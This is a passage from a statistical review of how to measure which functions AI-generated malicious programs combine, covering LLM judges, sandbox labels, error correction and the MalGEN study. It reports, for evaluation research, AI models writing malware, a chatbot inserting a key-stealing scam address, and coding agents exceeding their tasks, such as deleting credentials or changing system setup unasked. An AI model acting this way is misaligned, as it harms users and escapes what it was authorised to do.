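
### Language models as judges

A language model can read source code and list the functions it finds, much as evaluators use such models to mark several risk factors in a chatbot reply. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the 385 files that contained indicators in the hand-labelled PyPI packages. The models had to choose from the same 47 indicators. They were tested with five ways of prompting and up to three randomness settings, which produced 50,892 usable responses.

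With common indicators weighted more heavily, the models found 41% of the indicators, and 70% of those they reported were correct. They got at least one indicator right in 92.2% of responses and the complete set right in 135 responses (0.3%). These files often contain eight or nine indicators, so even a model with no false reports would rarely get the whole set right. If it found each of eight indicators 41% of the time, independently, it would find all eight in 0.08% of files.

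Error rates varied widely among the functions that matter most for harm. The models found 35% of the cases of Data Exfiltration, and 82% of their reports of it were right. They found 28% of the cases in which a program adds itself to the startup files, a form of persistence, but only 4% of those reports were right. About two-thirds of their reports of network functions were wrong. Ryan, Khalil and colleagues attribute such false reports to models reacting to familiar code. For example, the models often labeled a script that downloads a safe program as a Payload Dropper because it made a network request.

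The prompting method had little effect on the overall score for indicators but changed the kind of errors the models made. When the researchers gave the models no examples and no reasoning procedure, 2,938 responses left out indicators without adding false ones. When each model generated several answers and took the most common one, only 547 responses fit that pattern, and most both left out indicators and added false ones. The number of functions a program appears to have therefore depends partly on the prompt, even with the same model.

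Current models may score higher than this, because the only closed model in the test was GPT-4.1, from April 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Scores already varied widely among the tested models. On F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, Gemma 4 31B reached 0.65 for indicators and the weakest model 0.15. A researcher who uses a newer model as a judge still has to measure its errors on the capabilities in question.

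A system's reports can score well overall even when some capability labels are wrong or missing. *LCC-LLM* (Pedraza Pohlenz, Hadi and colleagues, 2026) gave its models source code reconstructed from Windows programs, a map of which functions call which, and relevant security references, and added a step for verifying claims. Across 43 types of malware-analysis task, the system's answers averaged 0.634 on semantic similarity, which measures how close two texts are in meaning. In a separate case study, all ten samples passed a check for a structured analysis. Neither figure measures the share of ATT&CK techniques that the system identified correctly.

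Some apparent errors by a judge are errors in the human labels. The human label for one PyPI package was a reverse shell, which gives an attacker remote control, but that code was commented out and could never run. The model had reported a shell command that did run. Comments can also mislead judges, as they might with Slopoly, an AI-written script whose comments claim a function that its code lacks.

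### Code that could run and code that did

Static analysis looks for the functions a program contains, while dynamic analysis records those it performs during a test, so the two can correctly report different numbers of functions. Suppose a program always sends a list of files to a server, and steals passwords only if a certain browser is installed. Static analysis can find both functions, but a sandbox without that browser records only the first.

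Sandboxes and capa can differ greatly in how often they assign the same label. Fujii and colleagues found that capa gave the Keylogging label to 532 of 3,918 files, or 14%, while the sandboxes gave it in four of 26,078 reports. The sandboxes gave the Security Software Discovery label (checking what protection the victim has installed) in 44% of reports, while capa gave it to three files. The comparison is not exact because the capa group contains only the files that capa could read, but that alone is unlikely to explain such large gaps. The Keylogging gap might arise because a keylogger may wait for a command or for somebody to type.

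An evaluator with labels from two extractors can take their union, counting a capability if either extractor reports it, or their intersection, counting it only if both do. Vasan and colleagues used the union of a vendor's sandbox reports and their own static rules as DeepCapa's reference labels, because the sandbox missed dormant code and the rules missed complicated behaviour. The table compares the two choices for a pair of invented extractors. Each reports a capability 60% of the time when it is present and 5% of the time when it is absent. There are ten possible labels, and all errors are independent.

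| Labels used | Finds one real function | Finds both of two real functions | Harmless programs that appear to combine two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One extractor | 60% | 36% | 9% |
| Union | 84% | 71% | 25% |
| Intersection | 36% | 13% | 0.03% |

Taking the union of several tools' findings detects far more real combinations but also reports far more false ones. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) gives an example of this trade-off in malicious code detection, reporting the results of four static tools on 18,137 Python packages. Together, the tools missed only 64 of the 8,543 malicious packages. But one tool flagged 11,420 places in the code and another flagged 4,955,383, so the second tool's flags would far outnumber the first's in any union. Static screening of agent skills also has low precision.

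The intersection, which keeps only the capabilities that both kinds of analysis detect, can remove real ones, because some capabilities are detected almost entirely by one kind, as Keylogging was by capa. Evaluators who record which extractor supplied each label don't have to apply one rule to every capability. Static evidence may be enough to show that a model wrote two functions into one file, but a claim that the functions work together needs evidence from a run.

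### How errors create and hide combinations

The sensitivity, or recall, of a label is the share of artifacts with a capability that receive the label. Its specificity is the share of artifacts without the capability that do not receive it. If specificity is 90%, the false-positive rate is 10%. Each additional label gives a harmless program another chance to receive a false one.

With m possible labels, each with a false-positive rate f and independent errors, the share of harmless programs that appear to combine at least two capabilities is

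1 − (1 − f)^m − m · f · (1 − f)^(m−1)

The first subtraction removes programs with no false label, and the second removes those with exactly one. With ten labels and a 10% false-positive rate for each, 1 − 0.349 − 0.387 leaves 26% of harmless programs with two or more false labels. At a 5% rate, the share is 9%. Longer lists need much lower false-positive rates. With all 227 techniques in the current ATT&CK catalogue for business networks, a 1% rate would make 66% of harmless programs appear to combine two or more techniques.

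Missed functions make a program appear to combine fewer functions than it does. If an extractor has 80% sensitivity and its misses are independent, it finds all three functions of a three-function program 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). It finds exactly two 38% of the time. In the remaining 10% or so, it finds one or none, so the program does not look like a combination unless the extractor also assigns false labels.

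Both kinds of error affect Sets A and B from the opening example. In Set A, each of the 100 programs has one function. In Set B, 25 programs have all four functions and the other 75 are harmless. The next table shows the expected counts for an extractor with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate on each of the four labels.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with two or more functions | 0 | 25 |
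| Programs that appear to have two or more | 22 | 28 |
| Programs with all four functions | 0 | 25 |
| Programs that appear to have all four | 0 | 10 |

When the extractor counts programs with "two or more" functions, it gives nearly the same result for a set with no combinations as for a set with 25. Counting programs with "all four" still separates the sets, because three false labels in the same program are rare, but it misses 15 of the 25 real cases. An evaluator using this extractor could report a fairly reliable minimum number of four-function programs but could say very little about pairs.

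### What errors do to association

Covariance measures whether two capabilities go together. It is the joint rate minus the product of the two marginal rates, so it is zero when the capabilities are unrelated. Earlier, x(i, j) was 1 if program i had the label for capability j. Let t(i, j) be 1 if the program truly has that capability, and let d(j) be the sensitivity of the label plus its specificity minus 1. The expected label is then

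(1 − specificity) + d(j) · t(i, j)

This equals the false-positive rate when the capability is absent and the sensitivity when it is present. Suppose that the errors on labels j and k are independent once the program's true capabilities are fixed, and that each error rate depends only on the label's own capability. The constant terms do not affect covariance, so what remains is

observed covariance = d(j) · d(k) · true covariance

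For the extractor above, d is 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7 for each label, so the observed covariance is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the true covariance. In Set B, the true marginal and joint rates are all 25% for any two functions, so their true covariance is 0.1875. In the extractor's output, the marginal rates rise to 27.5%, the joint rate falls to 16.75%, and the covariance falls to about 0.092. Lift, the joint rate divided by the product of the marginal rates, falls from 4 to 2.2. Independent errors weaken an association but do not create or reverse one, as long as both values of d are positive.

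Correlated errors add a second term, the average covariance of the errors within programs that have the same true capabilities. For example, a judge might mistake 10% of harmless programs for malicious ones and give each of those all ten labels. Each label would still have a 10% false-positive rate. Only 10% of harmless programs would appear to combine functions, compared with 26% if the errors were independent, but each would appear to combine all ten. Lift for any pair of labels would be 10, although no program has any of the capabilities.

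Missed detections can also make unrelated capabilities look associated if some programs are harder to read than others. Suppose two unrelated capabilities are each present in half of the programs in a collection, and half of the programs are packed. If an extractor finds 90% of the functions in unpacked programs and 10% in packed ones, it reports each capability in 25% of programs and both in 10.25%. Unrelated capabilities reported at those rates would appear together in only 6.25% of programs, and the excess is due entirely to packing.

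File size can also create false associations between capabilities. CrowdSource treats words in a file as clues to each capability, and another clue can only raise the probability. If three clues to a chat function have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the combined probability is 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.955. A large file with many bundled libraries contains more clues to every capability, so it will tend to receive several false labels at once. Analysing packed and unpacked programs separately, and large and small ones separately, reduces these false associations.

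### Correcting the rates with a checked sample

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests that also works for capability labels:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For one capability in Set B, the corrected rate is (0.275 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.7, or 25%, which matches the true rate. If errors are independent, an evaluator can also correct the covariance by dividing it by d(j) · d(k), then add the product of the corrected marginal rates to get the joint rate. For Set B, the joint rate is also 25%.

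The correction needs good estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If the observed rate is below the false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative answer, which usually means the data cannot distinguish a low true rate from zero. When sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, the denominator is close to zero and small sampling errors cause large changes in the result. The estimates should also come from programs like the ones being tested, because a sensitivity measured on old Windows malware may be badly wrong for new AI-written Python scripts.

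To get these estimates, people check a random subsample by hand, including programs that the extractor passed as harmless. With two capabilities, a program's true state and the extractor's report can each be neither, only the first, only the second, or both. The checked subsample shows how often each true state leads to each report, and the evaluator uses these frequencies to estimate the true rates from all the reports. This method allows for correlated errors between the two labels. It soon becomes impractical as capabilities are added, since ten labels have 1,024 possible combinations, so evaluators should choose the important pairs in advance.

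A simpler method directly corrects the estimated rate of one named combination. Suppose a language model judges 1,000 programs and finds the combination in 28% of them. People check a random 100 and find that the model wrongly reported the combination in 12 and missed it in four. Its rate in that sample was eight percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 20%. The standard error is about four points, roughly the same as from the 100 human decisions alone. With three false positives and one miss, the standard error would fall to about two points. Using a language model to judge thousands of programs therefore adds little precision unless it rarely disagrees with the people checking it.

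Vasan and colleagues checked part of their data in this way. DeepCapa had reported 512 labels, for techniques closely tied to particular API calls, that were missing from the reference data and so counted as false positives. They took apart the programs behind 95 of these and found the technique in 27 (28%), which the reference labels had missed. They then estimated that 139 of the 512 were correct, but they had examined up to ten cases per technique regardless of how common each was, so a careful estimate would weight each technique by its number of false positives. They did not check programs where both DeepCapa and the reference labels reported nothing, so functions that both missed remain uncounted.

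### Harmless programs as controls

A benign control is a harmless artifact made and analysed in the same way as the suspicious ones. It shows how many labels appear when there is no harmful function. Fujii and colleagues compared JoeSandbox reports on 1,533 clean files and 13,184 malicious ones, and found no statistically significant difference in frequency for 32 ATT&CK techniques. Some of these techniques were too rare to show a clear difference, but others appeared often in both groups. An ATT&CK label from a sandbox is weak evidence of harm if clean files receive it as often as malicious files do.

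Clean files from the internet are imperfect controls for AI-written programs, because packaging a Python script can itself trigger labels. The Shared Modules label in the MalGEN lists is a likely example. In Fujii and colleagues' data, capa gave that label to 87% of the malicious files it could read. The sandbox may also add labels. Each of Carpenter and Luo's virtual machines, for instance, ran a helper script with administrator rights, and if the recorder logged that script's actions as the sample's, every sample would get the same extra labels.

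The best controls come from the same model as the sample, are generated from harmless requests of similar length and complexity, and go through the same packaging tool and sandbox. Packaging and running a script that only prints one line is also useful, since any label it receives must come from the procedure. The PyPI test of language models included 93 harmless files, but the models only had to classify each as malicious or not, so the results don't show how often they would have wrongly assigned two or more functions to harmless code.

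Ruling out false combinations requires a fairly large number of harmless programs as controls. If none of 100 such programs shows a combination, the true false-combination rate could still be as high as about 3%, at a 95% confidence level. The evaluator should decide beforehand whether labels describe actions or purposes, because labeling a backup program as encrypting files is a false positive only if they describe purposes.

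Harmless controls still underestimate false combinations in programs with one real function, which need only one false label to look like a combination. With the extractor used for Sets A and B, 5% of harmless programs appear to have two or more of the four functions, compared with 22% of single-function programs. An evaluator counting combinations among harmful programs should therefore add a second control group of samples confirmed by hand to have exactly one function.

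## How many samples combine functions: counts, bounds and the MalGEN study

Labeling every sample produces a table with a row for each sample, a column for each capability, and a 1 or 0 in each cell. The table may have a thousand rows, so researchers usually publish a summary instead.

### Summaries of a multi-label table

Let N(i) be the number of labels in row i. The mean of N(i) over all rows is the label cardinality, or the average number of labels per sample. *Deep Learning for Multi-Label Learning* (2024) also defines label density, which is label cardinality divided by the number of possible labels, and label diversity, which is the number of distinct label sets that occur.

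The mean number of functions per sample equals the sum of the marginal rates, because adding up the table by rows gives the same total as adding it up by columns. A reader who has the marginal rates therefore learns nothing more from the mean, including how often samples combine functions. For example, four marginal rates of 25% give a mean of 1 in both Set A and Set B.

The full distribution of N(i) gives the share of samples with no labels, one label, two labels and so on. It separates Set A from Set B and shows when a few heavily labelled samples have raised the mean. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026) describes a database that assigns techniques to publicly known software vulnerabilities by following a chain of lookup tables. The median labelled vulnerability has eight techniques, but the mean is 13.3, because 19% of all vulnerabilities have 20 or more.

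The distribution still doesn't show which functions occur together. In one collection of 100 programs, 50 might steal passwords and send data out, while the other 50 find files and survive a restart. In another collection of 100, 50 might steal passwords and survive a restart, while the other 50 find files and send data out. In both collections, every program has two functions and every marginal rate is 50%, but only the first has programs that can both steal passwords and send them out.

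Researchers often reduce the distribution to the share of samples with at least n labels. This share is easy to understand, but the choice of n can determine the result. Every MalGEN program has at least three ATT&CK tactics, so all eight models score 100% at a threshold of three but differ at a threshold of six.

The joint rate of a named set, such as password theft with data exfiltration, is the best summary for a question about one particular attack, but it ignores every other combination. Twelve capabilities form 66 pairs and 220 triples, so a researcher who searches all of them for the most alarming one will usually find something to report.

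Knowing how often each pair of functions occurs together does not determine how often three functions occur together. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) traces one of the earliest examples of this kind to the mathematician Sergei Bernstein. Suppose a quarter of programs have none of the functions A, B and C, a quarter have only A and B, a quarter only A and C, and a quarter only B and C. Each function then appears in 50% of programs, each pair in 25%, and all three together in none. If instead a quarter have only A, a quarter only B, a quarter only C, and a quarter all three, the rates for single functions and pairs are the same, but 25% of programs have all three.

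The share of items with the most common label set also shows how varied the label sets are. *Multi-Label Quantification* (2022) reports this share for several datasets. One of them, Emotions, has six possible labels and a mean of 1.87 per item. It contains 27 different label sets, and 20.7% of items have the most common one. For malicious programs, a much higher share would suggest that the models keep writing the same program.

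### What MalGEN generated and found

The current version of Saha and Shukla's MalGEN study is much larger than the ten-sample version of June 2025. It uses 120 objectives, eight open code models and two operating systems (Windows and Linux), for a total of 1,920 settings. The models are small (1.3 to 7 billion parameters) and far weaker than the best current ones.

MalGEN's planner agent splits the objective into sub-tasks, a developer agent writes code for each one, and later agents join the pieces and package the result. Saha and Shukla obtained 977 programs that could run, or 50.9% of the settings, compared with 30.3% when a single model did the whole job. A program that runs may still lack some of the functions in its objective.

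The median number of ATT&CK techniques per program was between eight and ten, depending on the model, and the median number of tactics was four or five. Every program had at least three tactics. CodeLlama-7B had the largest share of programs with six or more tactics, at over 25%. The share was about 20% for three other models and slightly lower for the rest.

CodeLlama-7B's rate of six-tactic programs is lower when counted per setting rather than per program. Only 85 of its 240 settings produced a program, and a quarter of those programs, about 21, had six tactics, which is 9% of the settings. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B produced 195 programs from the same number of settings, so it would match that total if 11% of its programs had six tactics. Its actual share is somewhat below 20%, so it probably wrote more six-tactic programs per request than CodeLlama-7B did.

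The number of failures also matters for measuring combination. Of the 943 settings that produced no program, 171 failed because separately written parts did not fit together. More failed for several reasons at once. A rate among finished programs excludes these attempts, so it measures only how often finished programs combine functions. A rate per setting is closer to what a user of the system would experience.

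### What seven capability rates can establish

Saha and Shukla also report these capability rates from the MalXCap classifier:

| Capability | Share of programs |
|---|---|
| Scanning | 67.3% |
| Installed software exploration | 32.7% |
| Crypto-ransomware | 32.7% |
| Process injection | 30.4% |
| Capturing input | 30.0% |
| Altering configuration | 14.8% |
| Registry modification | 13.4% |

Whether these marginal rates support Saha and Shukla's conclusion that the programs combine several capabilities depends on how much the capabilities must overlap.

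The Fréchet bounds, which the mathematician Maurice Fréchet derived in 1935, give the smallest and largest possible overlap of two capabilities. If their marginal rates are p and q, then

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ joint rate ≤ min(p, q)

The upper limit holds because a combination can't be more common than its rarer part. The lower limit holds because some programs must have both capabilities if the two rates add up to more than 100%. The rates for scanning (67.3%) and software exploration (32.7%) add up to exactly 100%, so the two might never occur in the same program. Every program that explores installed software might also scan, which would give a joint rate of 32.7%. If the two were independent, the joint rate would be 0.673 × 0.327, or about 22%. The published rates are consistent with all three cases.

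All seven rates together do guarantee some combination, because they add up to 221.3%, or 2.21 labels per program. Let s be the share of programs with at least two of the seven capabilities. The smallest possible s comes from packing as many labels as possible into those programs. Each capability can use up at most s of its marginal rate there, and whatever is left over has to go into the other programs, which have room for only one label each. The five commonest capabilities add up to 193.1%, so

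193.1% − 5s ≤ 100% − s

and s is at least 23.3%. The two rarest capabilities don't affect the result, because their rates are below 23.3% and they fit entirely inside the packed programs. In a collection that reaches this minimum, 23.3% of programs have at least five capabilities, and every other program has exactly one.

The same rates are also consistent with every program having two or more capabilities. Suppose all the programs that do not scan (32.7%) both explore installed software and contain ransomware. This uses up the rates for those two capabilities. The rates for the remaining four capabilities add up to 88.6%, which is more than enough to give each of the scanning programs (67.3%) a second capability.

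Similar calculations give the limits for other thresholds:

| Capabilities out of the seven | Smallest possible share | Share if independent | Largest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 67.3% | 95% | 100% |
| At least two | 23.3% | 72% | 100% |
| At least three | 4.3% | 38% | 73.8% |
| At least four | 0% | 13% | 51.3% |

Saha and Shukla's conclusion therefore holds for roughly 230 of the 977 programs, if MalXCap's labels are correct. It may well hold for most of the others too, but the rates don't establish that. The independence column is only a reference point, since the rates don't show that the capabilities are independent.

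More published detail, such as how often each pair of capabilities occurs together, would narrow the range. Ramachandra and Natarajan describe a linear programme, a standard optimisation method, for cases where the rates for all pairs are known. The unknowns are the shares of samples with each possible label set, which must add up to 1 and match every published rate. Maximising the total share of samples with at least k labels gives the upper limit, and minimising it gives the lower limit. Seven capabilities have 128 possible label sets and twelve have 4,096, so the calculation is easy for MalXCap's output, although the number of sets doubles with each added capability.

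A much easier solution is to publish the distribution of N(i). MalXCap labels each program separately, so anyone who has calculated its marginal rates already has the data to count the programs with zero, one, two or more capabilities.

The tactic counts are stronger evidence than the capability rates because Saha and Shukla counted tactics within each program. A program with three tactics received labels from all three, so the counts require no assumptions about overlap. However, they don't show which tactics occurred together. Discovery and Defense Evasion were the most common tactics, and Execution was moderately common. A program could reach three tactics with those alone, without collecting, sending or damaging anything.

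### Where the combinations came from

The objectives in the study describe attacks with several stages, so programs planned and written from them are likely to combine functions. One example, from Saha and Shukla's 2025 version, is collecting information about a computer and sending it to a remote server. The results are evidence that small models can carry out a multi-part plan about half the time when the work is divided up for them, but they are weak evidence about what a model would combine without being asked to.

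Capability counts for the single-model programs could have separated the effect of the planner from the effect of the objectives. Both arrangements were given the same kind of objective, so if the single-model programs had fewer functions, the difference would point to the planner. Saha and Shukla compare only how many programs could run and do not report these counts.

The requests also can't account for all the labels. In the 2025 version, three worked examples each map to three ATT&CK techniques, while the sandbox reports for the ten samples list an average of 11.3 techniques. The models may have added functions that nobody requested, but there are several more ordinary explanations for a gap this large.

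Some of the gap comes from counting sub-techniques separately. In the two programs whose full lists the paper printed, merging sub-techniques into their parents reduced the totals by 28% and 18%. Similar reductions would lower the average from 11.3 to about eight or nine, still far above three. The worked examples may also list only the main techniques, while a sandbox reports whatever matches its rules.

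Automatic mapping can produce high technique counts by itself. The vulnerability database in *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* reached a median of eight techniques per entry without anyone running a program. A handful of techniques appeared on about half of the entries, which the paper attributes to the structure of the lookup tables. MalGEN's labels are more trustworthy because they come from observed behaviour, but a median of eight to ten techniques does not by itself show that a program does many different things.

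Ordinary computer activity is another likely source. *TGCM* (2026), a study of attack traces, warns that discovery techniques can generate many file, registry and process events that are also common in harmless work. Under its labelling rules, such an event counts only when other evidence, such as a matching process and command, ties it to the attack. System Information Discovery and File and Directory Discovery are among the most common techniques in the MalGEN programs. Without similar evidence, it is hard to tell a program that searches a victim's files from one that only looks for its own files.

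The labels that packaging can trigger may explain why all 977 programs have at least three tactics. The models failed in half of the settings, so one would expect at least a few of the successful programs to do only one thing, or very little. If packaging gave every program two tactics, a program reported with six could have as few as four from its own code. Subtracting two from every count could undercount the tactics in a program's own code, because a tactic counts only once even if both the packaging and the code would have triggered it.

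The study reports no harmless controls for its ATT&CK or MalXCap labels, though they would settle much of this. Saha and Shukla used 1,000 harmless and 1,000 malicious programs for each operating system to train seven detectors. In the test on generated samples, the detectors caught 63% to 76% of the malicious behaviour. Recorded system calls exist for the harmless programs, so running MalXCap on them would be an obvious first check.

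On average across the models, 45.7% of the generated programs triggered none of the antivirus engines on VirusTotal. Saha and Shukla argue that these programs are not benign, because their ATT&CK labels show malicious behaviour in several stages. That argument works only if harmless programs would not receive similar labels, and the study has no control to test this. Some of the undetected programs are probably malicious and new to the engines, while others may do very little.

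Finally, the 977 programs come from only 120 objectives, so they are not 977 independent observations.

### Requested, missing and unrequested functions

A count of functions means more when the evaluator compares it with the request. A requested function is one that the user asked for, a missing function is a requested one that the artifact lacks, and an unrequested function is one that the artifact has although the user didn't ask for it. For any artifact,

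functions present = functions requested − functions missing + functions unrequested

If a user asks for a program that steals passwords and sends data out, and the model writes one that steals passwords and survives a restart, the request and the program each have two functions. The count alone would suggest full compliance, even though the model left out one requested function and added one the user didn't request.

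Some unrequested functions are needed to carry out the requested one. A program usually has to find the files where passwords are kept before it can steal them, so an evaluator who counts finding files as an extra function would record one in almost every password stealer. Evaluators can avoid this by listing the functions that each request implies before generating any programs. The list for password theft would not normally include surviving a restart, since the program can steal the passwords in one run.

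A function can also look missing because the test prevented it. Saha and Shukla give this explanation for the lower rates of Collection, Exfiltration and Command and Control in their offline sandboxes. An evaluator should therefore check the code before concluding that the model ignored part of a request.

*MalTool* (2026) checks for missing functions in malicious tools for AI agents. It prompts a code model for one harmful behaviour per tool, then tests whether the tool performs it. If the behaviour depends on inputs or on the computer's configuration, the tool must pass all of several new test cases. This is a demanding test of whether the requested function is present, but it doesn't count anything else the tool does.

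AI-generated code can contain harmful functions even when the user asks for nothing harmful. In November 2024, a user asked ChatGPT for a script to buy cryptocurrency tokens and received code that sent their wallet's private key to a scam site. The user ran it and lost about $2,500. Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025), in *Scam2Prompt*, tested how often this happens by turning the text of known scam pages into ordinary-looking programming requests. On average, 4.24% of the programs generated by four models contained a malicious web address.

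Every request behind that figure started from a scam page, so it is not the rate for ordinary programming. The study's higher figures, in which seven newer models produced malicious addresses in 12.9% to 47.3% of cases, are even less suitable as general rates. Chen and colleagues tested those models on 1,377 prompts they had selected because all four earlier models failed on them. The results do show that a model can add a harmful function when the user has no malicious intent. Malicious web addresses are also a fairly narrow target, and the researchers note that counting other kinds of malicious code would raise the total.

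### Asking for one function and counting the extras

The most direct way to test whether models combine harmful functions without being asked would be to request one function and count any others that appear. No published study seems to have done this with malicious programs. The closest work is on coding agents doing harmless tasks, and it has some useful lessons for designing such a test.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents ordinary jobs, such as tidying a folder, and recorded actions that went beyond the request. In one scenario, an agent that should have removed two junk files also deleted the only copy of some login credentials. The researchers defined the forbidden actions in advance and counted a run as overeager if it included at least one.

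Qu and colleagues compared 76 pairs of scenarios whose prompts were identical except that only one in each pair stated what the agent was allowed to do. Removing that statement raised the overeager rate from 0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, and the rate also rose for the two other models they tested. However, these scenarios were a hand-picked pilot set, and the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points when the researchers also varied other features of the prompts. Still, a malware request with an instruction to "do only this" could easily hide a model's usual tendency to add things.

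In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) found a similar effect in an experiment with 72 people who used a language model to write Python. When participants had to spell out constraints, exceptions and things the code must not do, unsupported assumptions in the code fell by 59.5%. Unsupported assumptions and extra functions can both arise when a request leaves the model to fill a gap, though an unsupported assumption is not necessarily an extra function.

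The software around the model also affects its behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, an agent framework that pauses for user input more often. Comparisons between models should therefore use the same framework, and a result from MalGEN's pipeline may not carry over to a chatbot or another agent.

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, counted 11 kinds of misbehaviour by coding agents, including unrequested files, unrequested changes to the computer's setup and failure to complete the task. They give a rate for each kind and an average of the 11 rates, which is the label density. This average can't separate agents that do too much from agents that do too little, as two of their results on running and testing code show:

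| Measure | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agno with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 11 rates | 18.95% | 18.14% |
| Created unrequested files | 79% | 2.5% |
| Read too few or too many files | 73.5% | 97.5% |
| Changed the setup unnecessarily | 28% | 0.5% |
| Failed the task | 0.5% | 98% |

Claude Code nearly always finished the task but often left extra files behind, many of which were probably harmless test scripts. Agno, another agent framework, nearly always failed. A study of malicious programs should likewise report missing and unrequested functions separately, and identify which unrequested functions could be harmful.

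These rates are also high enough for the Fréchet bounds to be informative. Claude Code created unrequested files in 79% of runs and read the wrong set of files in 73.5%, so at least 52.5% of its runs had both problems. This minimum follows from the separate rates that Do and colleagues report, whether or not the two problems are independent. They don't report the combined rate.

An experiment on malicious programs could use several versions of each request, each naming one function without inviting or forbidding others. It would also need requests that name no harmful function and requests that name several, with the same model, packaging tool and sandbox throughout. People would have to check by hand a sample of the functions that appear to be unrequested, because a false label and a real unrequested function look the same in the table.

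The evaluator can measure some of these false labels with Atomic Red Team, an open-source library of small attack tests, each written to perform one ATT&CK technique. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) uses the library as a set of sessions with one known technique each, after hiding the technique identifiers in the commands so that a language model can't read off the answer. If an extractor gives these tests five labels on average, it will probably give extra labels to AI-written programs too. Some of the tests' extra labels would be correct, since one test may run several commands and involve supporting techniques. The tests also haven't gone through the packaging tool, so the evaluator still needs harmless AI-written controls.

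In an invented example, harmless programs receive an average of 2.0 labels, programs from one-function requests 3.2, and programs from four-function requests 5.6. Each requested function after the first therefore adds an average of 0.8 labels. If the first also added 0.8, programs from one-function requests would average 2.8 labels, not 3.2. The remaining 0.4 could be functions that the model adds whenever it writes malware, such as a way to survive a restart, or false labels that only malicious-looking code receives. Reading the code would show which. A model that adds something extra for every requested function would raise the 0.8 instead, so the evaluator should also match each label to the request.

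## Whether functions appear together more often than chance

If 40% of programs steal passwords and 30% send data out, about 12% would do both if the two functions were unrelated. This product of the two marginal rates is the independence baseline. If 20% of programs did both, that joint rate would be well above the baseline. But if each function appeared in half of all programs, the baseline would be 25%, and a joint rate of 20% would be below it. Researchers can measure the gap between a joint rate and its baseline in several ways, which can rank the same pairs of functions in opposite orders. The gap may also have little to do with the two functions themselves.

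### Six measures from one table

In an invented collection of 1,000 programs, 400 steal passwords, 300 send data out, and 200 do both.

| | Sends data out | Does not send data out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steals passwords | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Does not steal passwords | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Let a be the number of programs with both capabilities (200), b and c the numbers with only one (200 and 100), and d the number with neither (500). Six common measures are calculated from these four counts.

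- Support is another name for the joint rate, which is 200/1,000, or 20%.
- Confidence is the share of programs with one capability that also have the other. It depends on the direction: 50% of the password stealers send data out, but 67% of the programs that send data out steal passwords.
- Lift is the joint rate divided by the independence baseline, 20%/12%, or 1.67. Dividing the confidence by the marginal rate of the second capability (50%/30%) gives the same result.
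- The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. It equals (ad − bc) divided by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals, or 0.36. Unrelated capabilities have a phi of 0, and phi reaches 1 only if exactly the same programs have both.
- Jaccard similarity is a/(a + b + c), the share of programs with at least one of the two capabilities that have both. Here it is 200/500, or 0.40.
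- The odds ratio is ad/bc, or 5. Among password stealers, the odds of sending data out are 200 to 200, or 1. Among the other programs they are 100 to 500, or 0.2, which is a fifth as high. Unrelated capabilities have an odds ratio of 1.

The next table adds two pairs from collections of the same size. In the common pair, each capability appears in 900 programs, and 850 programs contain both. In the rare pair, each capability appears in 10 programs, and two programs contain both.

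| | Password theft and sending data | Common pair | Rare pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 20% | 85% | 0.2% |
| Confidence | 50% or 67% | 94% | 20% |
| Lift | 1.67 | 1.05 | 20 |
| Phi | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Jaccard | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Odds ratio | 5 | 17 | 31 |

The rare pair has by far the highest lift but the lowest phi and Jaccard similarity, while the common pair has the lowest lift and the highest phi. Lift can't exceed 1 divided by the larger marginal rate, so two capabilities that each appear in 90% of programs have a lift of at most 1.11, even if they always appear together. Two capabilities that each appear in 1% of programs can have a lift as high as 100. Sorting pairs by lift will therefore usually put rare pairs at the top.

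Jaccard similarity has the opposite fault. If two capabilities each appear in 900 of 1,000 programs and overlap as little as possible, they still appear together in 800, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.8. Mainali, Slud and colleagues (2022), in *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity*, show that the same Jaccard value can mean that two items appear together much more often than chance or much less often, depending on how common each item is. They recommend an estimate of the logarithm of the odds ratio instead, because it is centred on zero for unrelated items however common they are. In a study of plants on 16 Italian islands, Jaccard similarity made plant communities appear more stable on the more isolated islands, contrary to ecological theory, but the trend reversed when Mainali and colleagues used their measure.

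The odds ratio is probably the best of the six for comparing the strength of association between pairs with very different rates. It is unstable when b or c is small, and infinite if either is zero. It also doesn't show how often a user would receive a program with both functions. An evaluator who wants to know that still needs the joint rate, which is 425 times as high for the common pair as for the rare one.

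### Fisher's exact test

None of the six measures shows whether chance could easily have produced the overlap. Fisher's exact test does this by keeping the total for each capability fixed and calculating how often a random assignment would produce an overlap at least as large.

Suppose four of ten programs steal passwords, three send data out, and all three of those also steal passwords. There are 120 possible groups of three programs out of ten, and four of those groups contain only password stealers. The probability of such a large overlap by chance, called the p-value, is therefore 4/120, or 3.3%.

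For N programs, of which m(j) have capability j and m(k) have capability k, the probability that exactly s programs have both is

C(m(j), s) × C(N − m(j), m(k) − s) / C(N, m(k))

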